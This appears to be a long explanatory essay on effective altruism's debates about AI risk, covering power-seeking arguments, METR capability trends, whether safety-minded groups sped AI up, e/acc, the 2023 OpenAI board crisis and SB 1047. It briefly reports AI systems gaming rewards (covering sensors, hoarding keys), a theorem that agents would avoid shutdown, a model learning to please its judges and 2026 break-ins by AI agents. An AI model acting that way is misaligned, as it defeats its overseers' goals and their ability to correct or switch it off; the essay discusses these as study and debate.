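Only the third claim leads to catastrophe. Thorstad observes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Anyone arguing that AI would disempower humanity has to show that it would care about almost nothing else.

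Supporters of the theory point to cases where training went wrong. Researchers rewarded one system for reducing the number of dry tomatoes it could see, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. Another learned to open chests with keys, but when keys were plentiful it collected keys and ignored the chests. Thorstad replies that these were simple systems with crude goals, and that language models understand what people mean. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, to imagine being a superintelligence with the sole aim of curing cancer quickly. When he asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

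That test is weak evidence. A model's answer to a hypothetical question may differ from what it does over many hours of work with real tools, as the break-ins by AI agents in 2026 suggest. But those incidents do not establish the third claim either, because breaking into a computer falls far short of permanently disempowering humanity.

Thorstad also examines a 2021 mathematical result by Alexander Turner and colleagues. They took an agent that assigns values to possible outcomes and shuffled those values among the outcomes. For most shuffles, the agent does better by keeping its options open, so it would avoid being switched off, which removes nearly all of them.

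Thorstad answers that counting shuffles provides little evidence about any actual agent. He would help an old woman across the street and would hate to rob her. There are many crimes he could commit instead, so most shuffles of his values would make him a criminal. Yet he is in no danger of becoming one, because his upbringing did not shape his values at random. Training does not shape an AI system's values at random either, though it is much less reliable than Thorstad's comparison might suggest.

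He adds a thought experiment called Dreamland. Suppose engineers replace the single "off" state with a huge network that an agent can enter but never leave, made up of harmless states such as counting different numbers of sheep. By the theorem's logic, most agents would go in. Either that is true and engineers have an easy way to make AI safe, or the number of options does not predict what agents will do.

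Unlike Crary's objection, Thorstad's, if correct, weakens one of the main reasons for slowing AI down, which is that AI might seek dangerous amounts of power. He does not call for faster development. He says that policies based on existential risk, such as California's SB 1047 bill, need a stronger argument than they have, and that doubts about the risk make poverty and climate change relatively better causes.

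Some people building AI share his doubts. Häggström quotes Dario Amodei, who is "somewhat skeptical of this overly theoretical mode of thinking", and complains that Amodei never explains what he has seen in the laboratory that makes the danger smaller. Failing to prove that AI is dangerous also doesn't prove that it is safe. Thorstad shows that the leading arguments do not make catastrophe likely, but the version that counts only people alive today needs only about a 1% chance of catastrophe.

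### Language models as agents

Crary also raised a factual doubt in her talk, arguing that language models would need agency to improve themselves and set off explosive progress. She defined agency as the ability to step back from an impulse to believe or do something and ask whether one should. She saw no clear reason to expect language models to become "agentic". If people who think AGI is imminent are relying on unexplained new abilities to emerge, she said, their beliefs are "more religious than scientific".

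Language models could already do hours of work alone when she spoke. The testing group METR measures a model's time horizon. A model with a two-hour horizon completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours.

| When | Longest time horizon METR had measured | Source |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | about 1 hour | Kinniment and colleagues |
| January 2026 | about 5 hours | *I underestimated AI capabilities again* |
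| Spring 2026 | 12 hours | *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* |
| November 2026 | up to 27 hours, on new and harder tasks | Kinniment and colleagues |

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) give the newest figures in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. They found that horizons on METR's mostly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. The January figure comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, by a forecaster who now works at METR, and the spring figure comes from *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, an explainer for general readers.

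The trend in METR's time horizons is more certain than the individual horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a horizon measured at 27 hours could be anywhere between about 12 and 62 hours.

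In *General capability*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Lewis (2026) gives the more basic warning that no measure of AI has equal steps like those of a thermometer. A rise of one degree always means the same amount of warming, but a model with twice the time horizon is not necessarily twice as capable.

Models also do worse when nobody can check the answer automatically. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the results useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Choosing a good research question takes similar judgement, so this weakness could limit how far AI can improve itself without human help.

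Even so, AI already seems to be speeding up AI research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined one company from the inside. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR's main finding was that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors.) AI's own contribution to research probably accounted for most of the increase. Before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the reasoning properly.

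None of this tests agency in Crary's sense, since a program may work for 27 hours without ever considering whether it should. But she had said that self-improvement would require such agency, and the speed-up at Anthropic suggests that models can contribute to self-improvement before anyone has settled whether they reflect on what they do. Her moral objections don't depend on this prediction, and they may matter more if powerful AI is close.

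### Being right about AI

The sceptics' poor record on AI progress has changed some minds. Dylan Matthews, a former journalist, went to an effective altruism conference in 2015 expecting to hear about bed nets and caged hens, and found people talking mostly about AI. He then warned in *Vox* that speculation about a technology that didn't exist was distracting the movement from the world's poor. In April 2026 he wrote on the movement's forum that he had been wrong, and called his error extremely obvious.

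Matthews had assumed that if AI were so important, computer scientists, banks and insurers would be preparing for it. He now thinks those institutions are worse at prediction than he had supposed, and he has much more trust in the people who expected transformative AI. He cites two forecasters from the movement's circles, Ajeya Cotra and Peter Wildeford, whose predictions for 2025 were very accurate, although both underestimated AI companies' revenue.

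His essay clearly illustrates one link in the reinforcement claim, that progress in AI makes the movement look farsighted. He has an interest in the matter because he now works for Coefficient Giving. He admits that earlier futurists such as the Extropians made some very bad predictions, and he still doubts that AI will soon run robot factories in the desert. The movement's forecasters have sometimes erred by being too cautious. The METR forecaster made predictions about software in mid-January 2026 and found them much too conservative a month later.

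Foreseeing capable AI is different from knowing how dangerous it is or what to do about it. One commenter accepted that the movement had been right about AI progress but asked what its safety work had achieved. The commenter argued that companies have commercial reasons to understand and control their products, so they might have done much of the same research anyway. Films such as *The Terminator* had spread the fear of rebellious machines decades earlier. The commenter suspected that the movement would have done more good by sticking to malaria nets and hen welfare.

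Others replied that saving a child from malaria is worth much less if AI kills everyone a few years later. They also listed what members had helped to build, often by taking lower-paid jobs, including government safety institutes, independent testing organisations and training programmes. Another reader answered that nobody had shown that this work lowered the risk or that it would not have happened without effective altruism.

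Another commenter thought there was a stronger criticism than wasted effort. In their view, by interesting the future heads of AI companies in superintelligence, people who worried early about AI may have made the AI race start sooner and move faster.

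## 2022 to 2026: members argue over how much they sped AI up

For years, people who feared AI told one another not to speed it up, but few of them tried to slow it down. In December 2022, three weeks after ChatGPT came out, Katja Grace (2022) of the research group AI Impacts asked why in *Let's think about slowing down AI*. She thought her colleagues judged political plans much more harshly than engineering ones, because she had heard them treat designing a perfectly good superintelligence as a worthy challenge but an agreement not to build a dangerous one as a fantasy.

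She used "slowing down" to mean cutting the pace of the whole field, moving researchers from riskier projects to safer ones, or halting some kinds of work until there was good evidence that it was safe. She guessed, without much confidence, that some of this would help. She was more confident that members had dismissed the idea without thinking it through.

### Why members had avoided the idea

Some of the reasons were personal. Some members hoped AI would arrive in time to save them from dying of old age. Others loved technology and did not want to sound like Luddites. Many had friends who built AI and did not want to campaign against them.

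Others thought nobody could stop a valuable technology. Grace replied with a list of technologies that people had held back out of caution. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the bacterium killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Hardly any country pursues human cloning or the genetic editing of babies, and China imprisoned a scientist who edited babies' genes. Progress can be slow even when nobody opposes it. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody seriously tried to make a drug from it until 1939. None of these technologies had as much money behind it as AI has now, so the list shows only that long delays are possible.

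Members also assumed that a slowdown would need something close to a world government. Grace pointed out that nobody signs treaties against eating sand, because people know it is bad for them. If AI would probably kill whoever built it, telling people so might be enough to slow its development. She guessed that convincing the ten most important leaders of AI laboratories would produce a decent slowdown, though she admitted she had little evidence. Bostrom's warnings did not stop Musk and Altman from founding OpenAI, which is evidence against her guess.

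Some people said that campaigning for a slowdown would betray AI researchers who were friendly. She answered that these people were confusing a fear of retaliation with a moral duty. Many of those researchers were worried too. In a survey she cited, the median machine learning researcher put the chance of AI causing human extinction at 5–10%.

Grace was less convincing about regulation. Critics feared that ignorant officials would write bad rules, and she replied that bad rules would still slow AI development. But the safety researcher Rohin Shah warned that a slowdown might affect the most careful developers most. If the public demanded limits on "AGI companies", the limits might bind firms with safety teams and miss firms that claimed to be making only powerful tools, in which case AI would arrive later but be built by less careful developers.

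Some members thought a delay of a year or two was too short to matter. Grace countered that a year gives the world eight billion extra person-years, and only a tiny fraction of that time has to be spent on something useful. Governments can also change in that time, and public opinion can turn within weeks, as it did when Covid spread in February 2020.

### When a race is worth joining

Grace also questioned whether AI developers were in an arms race. In her simplest model, two players each decide whether to build. Building costs 1 unit, and a player who builds alone takes the other's 10 units. Each player does best by building, whatever the other does.

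She then supposed that if anyone builds, there is a 50% chance of a disaster that costs both players 10 units. A player's average payoffs become:

| | Rival builds | Rival waits |
|---|---|---|
| **You build** | −6 | −1 |
| **You wait** | −10 | 0 |

Each player should do what it expects its rival to do, whether that is building or waiting. Both are better off if neither builds, so they gain more from reassuring each other than from a head start.

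With Grace's payoffs, copying the rival is the best policy when the chance of disaster is between 45% and 90%. Below 45%, each player builds whatever the other does, and above 90% neither builds. But she chose the stakes arbitrarily, and the loss from extinction would be far more than ten times the price of building AI. If each player lost 100 units in a disaster, copying would be best from about 8% upwards. Dario Amodei's estimate of a 10–25% chance of catastrophe falls in that range. The more dangerous people think AI is, the less a rival's existence justifies building it, unless they are sure the rival will build it.

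Grace's spreadsheet model covers that last case. Two developers divide their effort between safety and speed, and the rival spends nothing on safety. Unsafe AGI has a 7% chance of causing doom and a further 7% chance of locking in a mediocre future. The rival is also slightly more likely to misuse AGI if it succeeds. In the model, the first developer should put everything into safety and let the rival win, because half the benefit of its safety work passes to the rival. Most people would probably say it should race instead, and the result could reverse if the rival ignored the research. Grace thought her models were probably not very good, and used them only to show that the case for racing is far from obvious.

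### The charge that members sped AI up

Oliver Habryka, who runs the rationalist forum LessWrong, thought effective altruism and related communities had played a substantial part in founding DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. He believed they had brought AI closer, with "a quite large counterfactual effect on AI timelines". He would have felt better about a world without the three companies, though he was uncertain.

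The economist Tyler Cowen quoted him in Marginal Revolution's *EA, AI, and the rationality community* and credited the movement with remarkable influence. Cowen also argued that nobody can separate interest in funding AI safety from AI progress, because without progress there would be no real interest in safety. His argument supports half of the reinforcement claim, that progress brings the movement attention and money, but it doesn't show that funding safety research makes AI arrive sooner.

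A long essay on LessWrong in 2025 tried to show how the speed-up happened. Its author called the researchers who later led Anthropic "moderate accelerationists" and acknowledged that the essay was a one-sided critique. Much of its evidence comes from *Empire of AI*, a history of OpenAI by the journalist Karen Hao. In 2019, when a project that used a few dozen chips was considered large, Dario Amodei wanted to train GPT-3 on all 10,000 chips in a new Microsoft supercomputer. Some colleagues wanted to scale up more gradually. Amodei argued that OpenAI should build larger models as fast as possible but delay releasing them, which would leave time to make them safe.

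OpenAI started selling access to GPT-3 in June 2020, sooner than Amodei had intended. By then he and several future co-founders of Anthropic had published their paper on scaling laws, which showed competitors what to expect from larger models. The essay concedes that people from outside the safety community, such as Ilya Sutskever and Alec Radford, also did much of this work.

The same author accused safety-minded donors of falling for one careful-sounding company after another. Jaan Tallinn, who invested in DeepMind and Anthropic, answered that AI would have come nearly as fast without his money. But he accepted that the criticism was fair under one theory of decision-making, in which people should choose as if they were also choosing for everyone who reasons as they do. All the small investors who reason, correctly, that their own money changes little may together have a large effect.

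Richard Ngo, who joined DeepMind in 2018 and OpenAI in 2021, told a similar story in *What just happened?* (2026). He wrote that until 2019, DeepMind paid little attention to language models because its leaders expected AGI to come from agents that learned in virtual worlds. Then Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher, arrived from OpenAI and persuaded colleagues that language was enough. In 2020, Irving helped start DeepMind's first large language model, Gopher.

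At OpenAI, some safety researchers worked on WebGPT, a model that could look things up online, partly because they thought looking things up would make it more honest. WebGPT became the direct predecessor of ChatGPT. A former team member described ChatGPT to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web".

People disagree about how much the safety researchers' methods contributed to ChatGPT. Paul Christiano, who helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, thinks ChatGPT would have had much the same effect if OpenAI had simply trained it on examples of good conversations. Ngo doubts this. In an OpenAI test, people preferred answers from a small model trained with human feedback to answers from a model more than 100 times larger trained without it. But one reader objected that the small model had learned to please the people who judged the test, so the result probably exaggerates the method's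 value.

### Guesses at the size of the effect

A few people have tried to estimate the speed-up. The 2025 essay suggests that OpenAI's existence brought a product like ChatGPT forward by at least a few years. Two more guesses come from 2023 discussions among members, one about Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant to OpenAI and the other about whether careful AI companies do more good than harm.

| Who guessed | Cause | Estimated effect |
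|---|---|---|
| Author of the 2025 essay | OpenAI's existence | A product like ChatGPT at least a few years earlier |
| Commenter who defended the 2017 grant | People with effective altruist motives working at OpenAI | Timelines 6 months to 3 years shorter |
| Critic of careful companies | Anthropic's existence | Timelines 3 to 5 months shorter, and more later |

These figures measure the effects of different things, so averaging them would be meaningless. None of the three published a model or data behind their estimate. The commenter in the second row thought the money itself had mattered very little, and that the grant was not the reason most of those people worked at OpenAI.

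The critic in the third row argued that competition from Anthropic had made OpenAI release ChatGPT and GPT-4 sooner. A defender of careful companies replied that releasing a product some months early does not bring transformative AI forward by the same number of months, because OpenAI and its main rivals already had plenty of money and would have kept training models whether or not the public could use them. The defender added that an early release also alerted politicians sooner. The critic thought the competition had sped up AI by more than it sped up those products, because early success attracts investment, chips and talent, which speed up later development.

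The defender's argument was stronger than the critic's on products but weaker on investment. ChatGPT brought billions of dollars into the field, some of which bought chips that nobody would otherwise have ordered so soon. However, if GPT-4 would have attracted the same investors a few months later, most of the difference ChatGPT made would have disappeared.

### Would others have built it anyway?

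The usual defence is that another company would soon have built the same systems. Google had invented the transformer, the design behind GPT, and computing power was getting cheaper every year. Hao disagrees, reporting that Google's leaders rejected a plan to pool the company's computing power for one giant model and changed their minds only after ChatGPT alarmed them. Chinese companies also waited for proof that such models could make money.

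Ngo thinks Hao goes too far in saying that only OpenAI could have started the race, because she underrates the effect of cheaper computing. But he also sees a weakness in the defence that someone else would have gone ahead anyway, because the most likely candidate was often another group of safety researchers making the same argument. If OpenAI's safety staff went ahead because DeepMind would, and DeepMind's went ahead because OpenAI would, each group may be right that the work would have happened without it, even if it would not have happened without both.

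Members can honestly give two answers about how much they sped AI up. Removing one person, or even one company, might have delayed AI by weeks or months, while removing everyone who went into AI because of the movement's ideas might have delayed it by years. The first estimate is more useful to someone considering a job offer, and the second to someone judging the movement.

The defender of careful companies thought the danger had also shrunk over time. In mid-2022 this writer worried a good deal that such a company might speed AI up. After ChatGPT, so much money was already going into AI that one more careful company seemed to add much less to the pace. This is plausible, but the argument gets stronger whenever anyone speeds AI up, including the people who make the argument.

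### Building early to avoid a leap later

Some members went further and argued that early progress made the world safer. They worried about an "overhang", a stock of unused chips and methods that could let AI advance suddenly. An overhang is also one of Bostrom's worries about a pause. OpenAI used up some of the overhang by building large models early, and Christiano has guessed that this did more good than all the additional safety research that slower progress would have allowed.

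Ngo objects that people can use this argument to defend speeding up anything. Someone who improves algorithms can say that chips will be the bottleneck later, and someone who raises money for chips can say the same about algorithms. If everyone does this, nothing is left to hold progress back. He adds that spending on AI has paid for huge numbers of new chips, not just used up existing ones. AI investment accounted for 39% of American economic growth in the first nine months of 2025. Altman also used the overhang argument, and Ngo stopped believing him after hearing that Altman planned to raise enormous sums for new chip factories.

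The argument is more credible for 2019, when existing hardware could support much larger models than anyone had trained, than for today, when companies order chips faster than factories can make them.

### Counting the whole movement

In 2026 members also argued about capacity-building, which means recruiting and training people to work on catastrophic risks. One suggested that DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic were loosely the result of such work. If so, that work had probably been strongly harmful so far.

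Habryka, who had earlier stressed the effect on timelines, answered that anyone who counts the companies as a harm must also count the wider movement as a benefit. He said the movement had given the world a group of people with a long public record of worrying about AI, whom others could ask for advice, and that this might outweigh the harm from the acceleration. Another participant thought that without the movement, the world would have faced the same risks slightly later but with less awareness of them. This person expected new recruits to speed AI up very little, because so many other people were now building it.

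Habryka's accounting rule is fair, but it does not settle whether the good outweighs the harm. He himself expected some capacity-building to be extremely good and some extremely bad, depending on where it sent people. He worried about programmes that put people in jobs with an incentive to build more powerful AI, and preferred those that put them in positions where their main incentive was to help others understand what was happening. A fellowship that places half its graduates at AI companies and half in independent testing might do both kinds of capacity-building in the same year.

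### A worked trade-off

The dispute is about three numbers: how many months a company brings transformative AI forward (*t*), how many percentage points each month of preparation would have cut from the risk of catastrophe (*h*), and how many points the company's safety work cuts from that risk. The speed-up adds *t* × *h* points of risk, so the company leaves the world safer only if its safety work cuts the risk by more than that.

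For illustration, suppose *t* is 4 months, the middle of the critic's guess about Anthropic, and *h* is 0.1 points. The speed-up then adds 0.4 points of risk. If the company's safety work lowers the risk by 1 point, the net effect is a 0.6-point reduction. The next table keeps that 1 point fixed and varies the other two guesses.

| Months lost (*t*) | Value of a month (*h*) | Risk added (*t* × *h*) | Overall result |
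|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.1 points | 0.4 points | 0.6 points safer |
| 4 | 0.5 points | 2 points | 1 point more dangerous |
| 24 | 0.1 points | 2.4 points | 1.4 points more dangerous |
| 24 | 0.02 points | 0.48 points | 0.52 points safer |

The 4 months is a guess, and the other inputs are invented. Still, reasonable people could hold any of the four combinations, and the company would be helpful under some and harmful under others. If its safety work were worth only 0.3 points, the company would do harm in every row.

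Such guesses diverged widely in the 2023 discussion of the OpenAI grant. The commenter who defended the grant thought that speeding up the race by 0.001% would be an amazingly good trade for making OpenAI 5% more focused on safety, though he suspected that the real speed-up was much larger. Another member felt that even a 0.1% speed-up would outweigh the same benefit, but said a decent counterargument might change his mind. If transformative AI were 20 years away, 0.001% would be less than two hours and 0.1% about a week. The first commenter estimated the speed-up from staff with effective altruist motives at up to three years, which would be 15%.

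People disagree about *h* mainly because they disagree about how safety research works. If it consists largely of theory, researchers can do it before powerful models exist, and every lost month leaves less time for it. If it consists largely of experiments on the latest models, researchers could not have done much of it in 2018, and an earlier GPT-3 let them start sooner. Extra months would also help governments write rules and hospitals defend their computers, whatever kind of research turned out to work. One defender of the companies therefore took too narrow a view in arguing that acceleration matters a great deal only to people who expect such experiments to fail and theory to succeed.

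A month may also matter more at some times than at others. Ngo quotes Carl Shulman's view that a pause would do much more good later, when AI is closer to being dangerous. If that is right, losing months around 2020 did little harm, provided that the early speed-up did not also shorten the later period.

The formula treats speed and safety as separate, although some work, such as training with human feedback, affects both. A company that counts the safety gain from such work also has to include the speed-up in *t*.

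### Evidence that would narrow the guesses

Google's and DeepMind's internal plans from 2019 to 2022 would help most in estimating *t*, because they would show how large a language model each intended to train before ChatGPT appeared, and whether Irving's arrival changed DeepMind's budget. Microsoft's records could show whether it would have invested $1 billion in OpenAI without seeing an enlarged GPT-2. According to Hao, Bill Gates was the last senior holdout against the investment until researchers showed him the model in April 2019. If Microsoft would have invested anyway, the safety researchers who had helped to scale up GPT-2 made less difference.

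*Have we already lost?* (2026) observes that Anthropic has become competitive with OpenAI despite having less computing power, while xAI and Meta, which have substantially more than Anthropic, seem to be struggling to match it. Money and chips are evidently not enough, so Anthropic's researchers may have been hard to replace. That weakens the defence that others would soon have done the same work. *Have we already lost?* also points out that Anthropic's success makes plans that rely on a careful company at the frontier look more realistic.

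Researchers could estimate *h* by listing the safety methods that companies now depend on and checking which of them required the largest models of their day. Outside tests of how well those methods work would help estimate the third number, the risk removed by a company's safety work. A comparison of companies would also help if it showed which precautions competitors adopted only after Anthropic did.

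Ngo now favours theoretical safety research, so he has a stake in the answer. He wants people to state publicly which beliefs their decisions depend on, and to say when those beliefs change. Anthropic held back its first Claude model in 2022 and wrote in March 2023 that it did not wish to advance the rate of AI progress. But it set no test that outsiders could use to tell whether it still kept to that aim once its models had caught up with OpenAI's.

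## 2023 to early 2025: opponents accuse the movement of slowing AI down

While effective altruists argued over how much they had sped up AI, a new movement accused them of slowing it down. *Tech Strikes Back*, in The New Atlantis, reports that an anonymous Twitter user called Beff Jezos introduced "effective accelerationism", or e/acc, in May 2022 and described it as a product of the "tech Twitter schizosphere". Supporters called people who feared AI "doomers" and people who wanted to slow it "decels". In December 2023, *Forbes*' *Who Is BasedBeffJezos, The Leader Of The Tech Elite's 'E/Acc' Movement?* identified Jezos as Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google. By then the investors Marc Andreessen and Garry Tan had put "e/acc" in their online profiles.

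### What e/acc believes

Beff Jezos and bayeslord (2022) base their argument in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* on the physicist Jeremy England's idea that matter can rearrange itself to capture more energy and use it up faster. In their account, life spreads because living things do this well, and intelligence helps them find more energy. Companies and states compete for resources in much the same way. They see capitalism as a form of intelligence too, because it directs resources to whatever helps civilisation grow. The goal of e/acc is to speed this process up and so follow the "will of the universe".

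Their second argument, which doesn't depend on the physics, is that governments see only part of what happens in an economy, and the information loses detail at each step up the hierarchy. A corrupt official at the top can do damage everywhere at once. Rules also make companies more alike, so society learns from fewer experiments. They say the free market should find uses for new technologies, and contrast this with the "anti-AGI factions of EA".

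Effective accelerationists adapted effective altruism's name and used its question, how to do the most good, to argue against it. Fortune (2023) reported that Verdon and his allies considered technological progress, almost regardless of the consequences, the only ethical course. In October 2023 Andreessen published a manifesto that compared slowing AI to murder, because people would die who might have been saved by AI. Bostrom had also counted the lives lost to delay, but he concluded that safety should come first.

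The argument from physics is the weakest part, because even if the universe favours beings that use more energy, it does not follow that people ought to help. One reader of the *Notes* imagined a doctor who won't treat a woman's cancer because the nitrogen in her body will feed younger living things. People who want AI for new medicines may also dislike the argument's conclusion, since Jezos and bayeslord profess "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate" and expect intelligence to move into machines.

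The argument about governments is better, and it explains why a ministry would be bad at deciding what chatbots are for. It works less well for a disaster that nobody survives, because markets depend on people learning from failed experiments. Supporters of e/acc generally answer that the risk of extinction is negligible. If they are wrong, the case for leaving everything to competition is much weaker.

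### OpenAI's board fires Altman

Most people outside the technology industry first heard of this quarrel in November 2023, when OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman. According to Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem*, three board members worked at the company: Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever. The three independent directors were Quora co-founder Adam D'Angelo, entrepreneur Tasha McCauley and Georgetown University researcher Helen Toner.

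Toner and McCauley both had ties to effective altruism. According to Ben Landau-Taylor's *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* (2025), Toner had worked for Holden Karnofsky and took over his seat on the board. Semafor reported that McCauley sat on the board of Effective Ventures, one of the movement's main institutions. An OpenAI spokesman had said that none of the directors were effective altruists, and The Daily Beast's *How AI Doomerism Caused OpenAI’s Sam Altman Firing Fiasco* ridiculed this denial. The spokesman may have been right that none of them called themselves effective altruists. Toner and McCauley had only two of the board's six votes, so they also needed D'Angelo and Sutskever to remove Altman.

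On 17 November 2023 OpenAI fired Altman, announcing that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board". The directors gave no examples, and others offered their own explanations. Vinod Khosla, OpenAI's first venture investor, had money at stake. In *OpenAI’s Board Set Back the Promise of Artificial Intelligence*, he blamed the directors' "religion" of effective altruism. A week after the firing, McMillan and Seetharaman (2023), in *How Effective Altruism Split Silicon Valley—and Fueled the Blowup at OpenAI*, also treated the movement as central to the events.

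Good Morning America reported that nearly all of OpenAI's 800 employees signed a letter demanding Altman's return and the board's resignation. Microsoft announced that it had hired Altman and Brockman. Altman was chief executive again four days after the firing, and Toner and McCauley soon left the board.

### Why the directors did it

Later testimony mostly supports the board's stated reason. The *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, from Musk's lawsuit, records sworn testimony from October 2025. Sutskever had written the independent directors a 52-page memo, probably at D'Angelo's request, in which he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. He wanted the board to fire Altman, had considered the idea for at least a year, and had waited until most directors were no longer obviously friendly with Altman. Much of the push therefore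 came from a co-founder who had no job in the movement.

The memo was a weak basis for such a decision. Most or all of its screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, and Sutskever did not check her accounts with the other people involved. He later called the process rushed and the board inexperienced.

In May 2024, Toner said that Altman had withheld information for years and sometimes lied outright, and that the board had learned about ChatGPT's launch on Twitter (Fortune, 2024). *An evaluation of Helen Toner’s interview on the TED AI Show* presents the Twitter story as true but as doubtful proof of misconduct. The model behind ChatGPT had been publicly available since March 2022, and nobody has produced a rule that required Altman to tell the board about the launch.

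The law firm WilmerHale investigated Altman's firing for OpenAI's new board. According to OpenAI's summary, the firm found a breakdown in trust and concluded that concerns about product safety or the pace of development had not led to the decision. The new board, which declared "full confidence" in Altman after the review, had reasons to welcome that conclusion, but it also matches what the old board had announced.

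However, honesty and safety are hard to separate completely. In May 2026, Murati testified that Altman had falsely told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the company's internal safety board (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury*). A director who worried about dangerous AI would have taken such a lie especially seriously. Toner and McCauley told the same court about their doubts over Altman's truthfulness (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Musk's lawyer said that seven former OpenAI officials had called Altman untrustworthy (DW).

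The best evidence for an ideological motive comes from after the firing. Sutskever testified that within two days the board discussed a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. He opposed it and remembered Toner as the director who supported it most. The talks ended almost at once over practical obstacles that Anthropic raised. Marketing AI Institute reported that Toner publicly denied arranging the call and said he was wrong to remember other directors as supportive. Sutskever still owned a stake in OpenAI, and he thought the company was probably paying for his lawyers.

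He also recalled executives warning the directors that OpenAI would collapse without Altman, which would betray its mission. Toner answered that letting the company be destroyed could be consistent with the mission. Her remark shocked people, but OpenAI had promised in its Charter to stop competing if a safer project came close to building AGI. The remark suggests that she would have accepted the end of OpenAI, but it does not establish that she fired Altman to bring that about. A merged OpenAI and Anthropic would also still have been building AGI.

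Fortune (2023) compared the crisis at OpenAI with the collapse of FTX, and many people saw it as effective altruism's second humiliation in about a year. It was a defeat for one of the movement's plans. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million partly to gain influence over it, but the directors with ties to the movement lost their seats within days of dismissing the chief executive. The board had the legal power to dismiss him, but it could not stop the staff from following him to Microsoft. The episode is poor evidence that effective altruists slowed AI down, since nothing in the testimony suggests that it delayed a model.

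### Scott Alexander's reply

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist whose blog has many readers in the movement, answered the critics at the end of November in *In Continued Defense of Effective Altruism* (2023). He complained that people on the left and right accused the movement of opposite faults, and that they seemed to remember only its support for Bankman-Fried and the turmoil at OpenAI. He responded with a list of its achievements. He estimated that effective altruists had saved about 200,000 lives, mostly through cheap health programmes in poor countries, and had persuaded companies to free hundreds of millions of hens from cages.

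Alexander's figures are a strong answer to anyone who thinks the movement has done nothing useful, since a botched boardroom fight does not undo the saving of 200,000 lives. But a critic who thinks AI could kill billions, or cure most diseases, can accept those figures and still believe the movement's effect on AI matters more.

His defence also lists achievements in AI that critics hold against the movement. He credited it with developing reinforcement learning from human feedback, which he described as a key to ChatGPT, and with helping to found Anthropic. People who accuse effective altruists of speeding AI up cite both examples. He also counted the movement's influence on AI policy in Washington as a success, while its other critics considered that influence the main problem.

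### Advisers in Washington

A month before the OpenAI crisis, Brendan Bordelon reported in Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023) that Open Philanthropy was paying for more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The money went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that places technology specialists in government. Some fellows worked for politicians who were drafting AI rules. Open Philanthropy and Horizon replied that the programme did not push a particular policy and supplied expertise the government lacked.

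The critics in Bordelon's article thought that talk of distant catastrophe would distract Congress from present harms, and that licences for powerful models would protect leading companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic from competitors. Both companies had received money from donors close to the movement. The critics were less concerned that the fellows would slow AI, but later opponents, including Trump's adviser David Sacks, cited the same network as evidence that effective altruists wanted to hold the industry back.

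Landau-Taylor reports that in 2023 Open Philanthropy gave $10.5 million for work on AI governance to RAND, a research institute that advises the American government. RAND's president, Jason Matheny, could decide how to spend it. Matheny had worked at Bostrom's institute in Oxford and was briefly a trustee of the body that helps to oversee Anthropic. Landau-Taylor puts Open Philanthropy's spending on smaller AI policy organisations at about $15 million in 2024.

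Grants and job titles are good evidence that the network had access to policymakers. They are weaker evidence of influence, because a senator can ignore a fellow's advice, and weaker still as evidence that the network slowed AI down. A fellow who helps write a rule requiring companies to report their largest training runs has changed policy without delaying any model. To show a delay, critics would have to name a rule that the network secured and a project that the rule delayed.

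### The fight over SB 1047

California came close to passing such a rule in 2024. State senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill, SB 1047, in February. One of its sponsors was the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, a research group that had received grants from Open Philanthropy. The bill applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

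Developers of these models would have had to write and follow a safety plan, hire outside auditors and keep the ability to shut a model down. The state could have sued a company that broke these rules if its model caused a disaster, such as mass deaths or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack. The bill would also have protected employees who reported dangers.

Andreessen's investment firm, Meta, Google and OpenAI opposed the bill. Critics worried most about its effect on open models, which anyone can download and alter. They objected that the original developer could be held liable if a stranger retrained its model to help with cyberattacks. Wiener amended the bill so that anyone who spent more than $10 million on retraining became responsible for the result. The original developer remained responsible for cheaper changes, and removing a model's safeguards can cost very little.

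Anthropic asked for changes and then gave the bill lukewarm support, writing in August that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. OpenAI, the other frontier company that had taken money from donors close to effective altruism, opposed the bill. Musk, who was then running xAI, supported it.

The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He objected that it regulated models by size and cost, and argued that a small model used in a hospital or power grid might be more dangerous than a large one that answers trivial questions. Supporters could reply that the bill was meant to prevent catastrophes, which they expected the most capable models to cause first.

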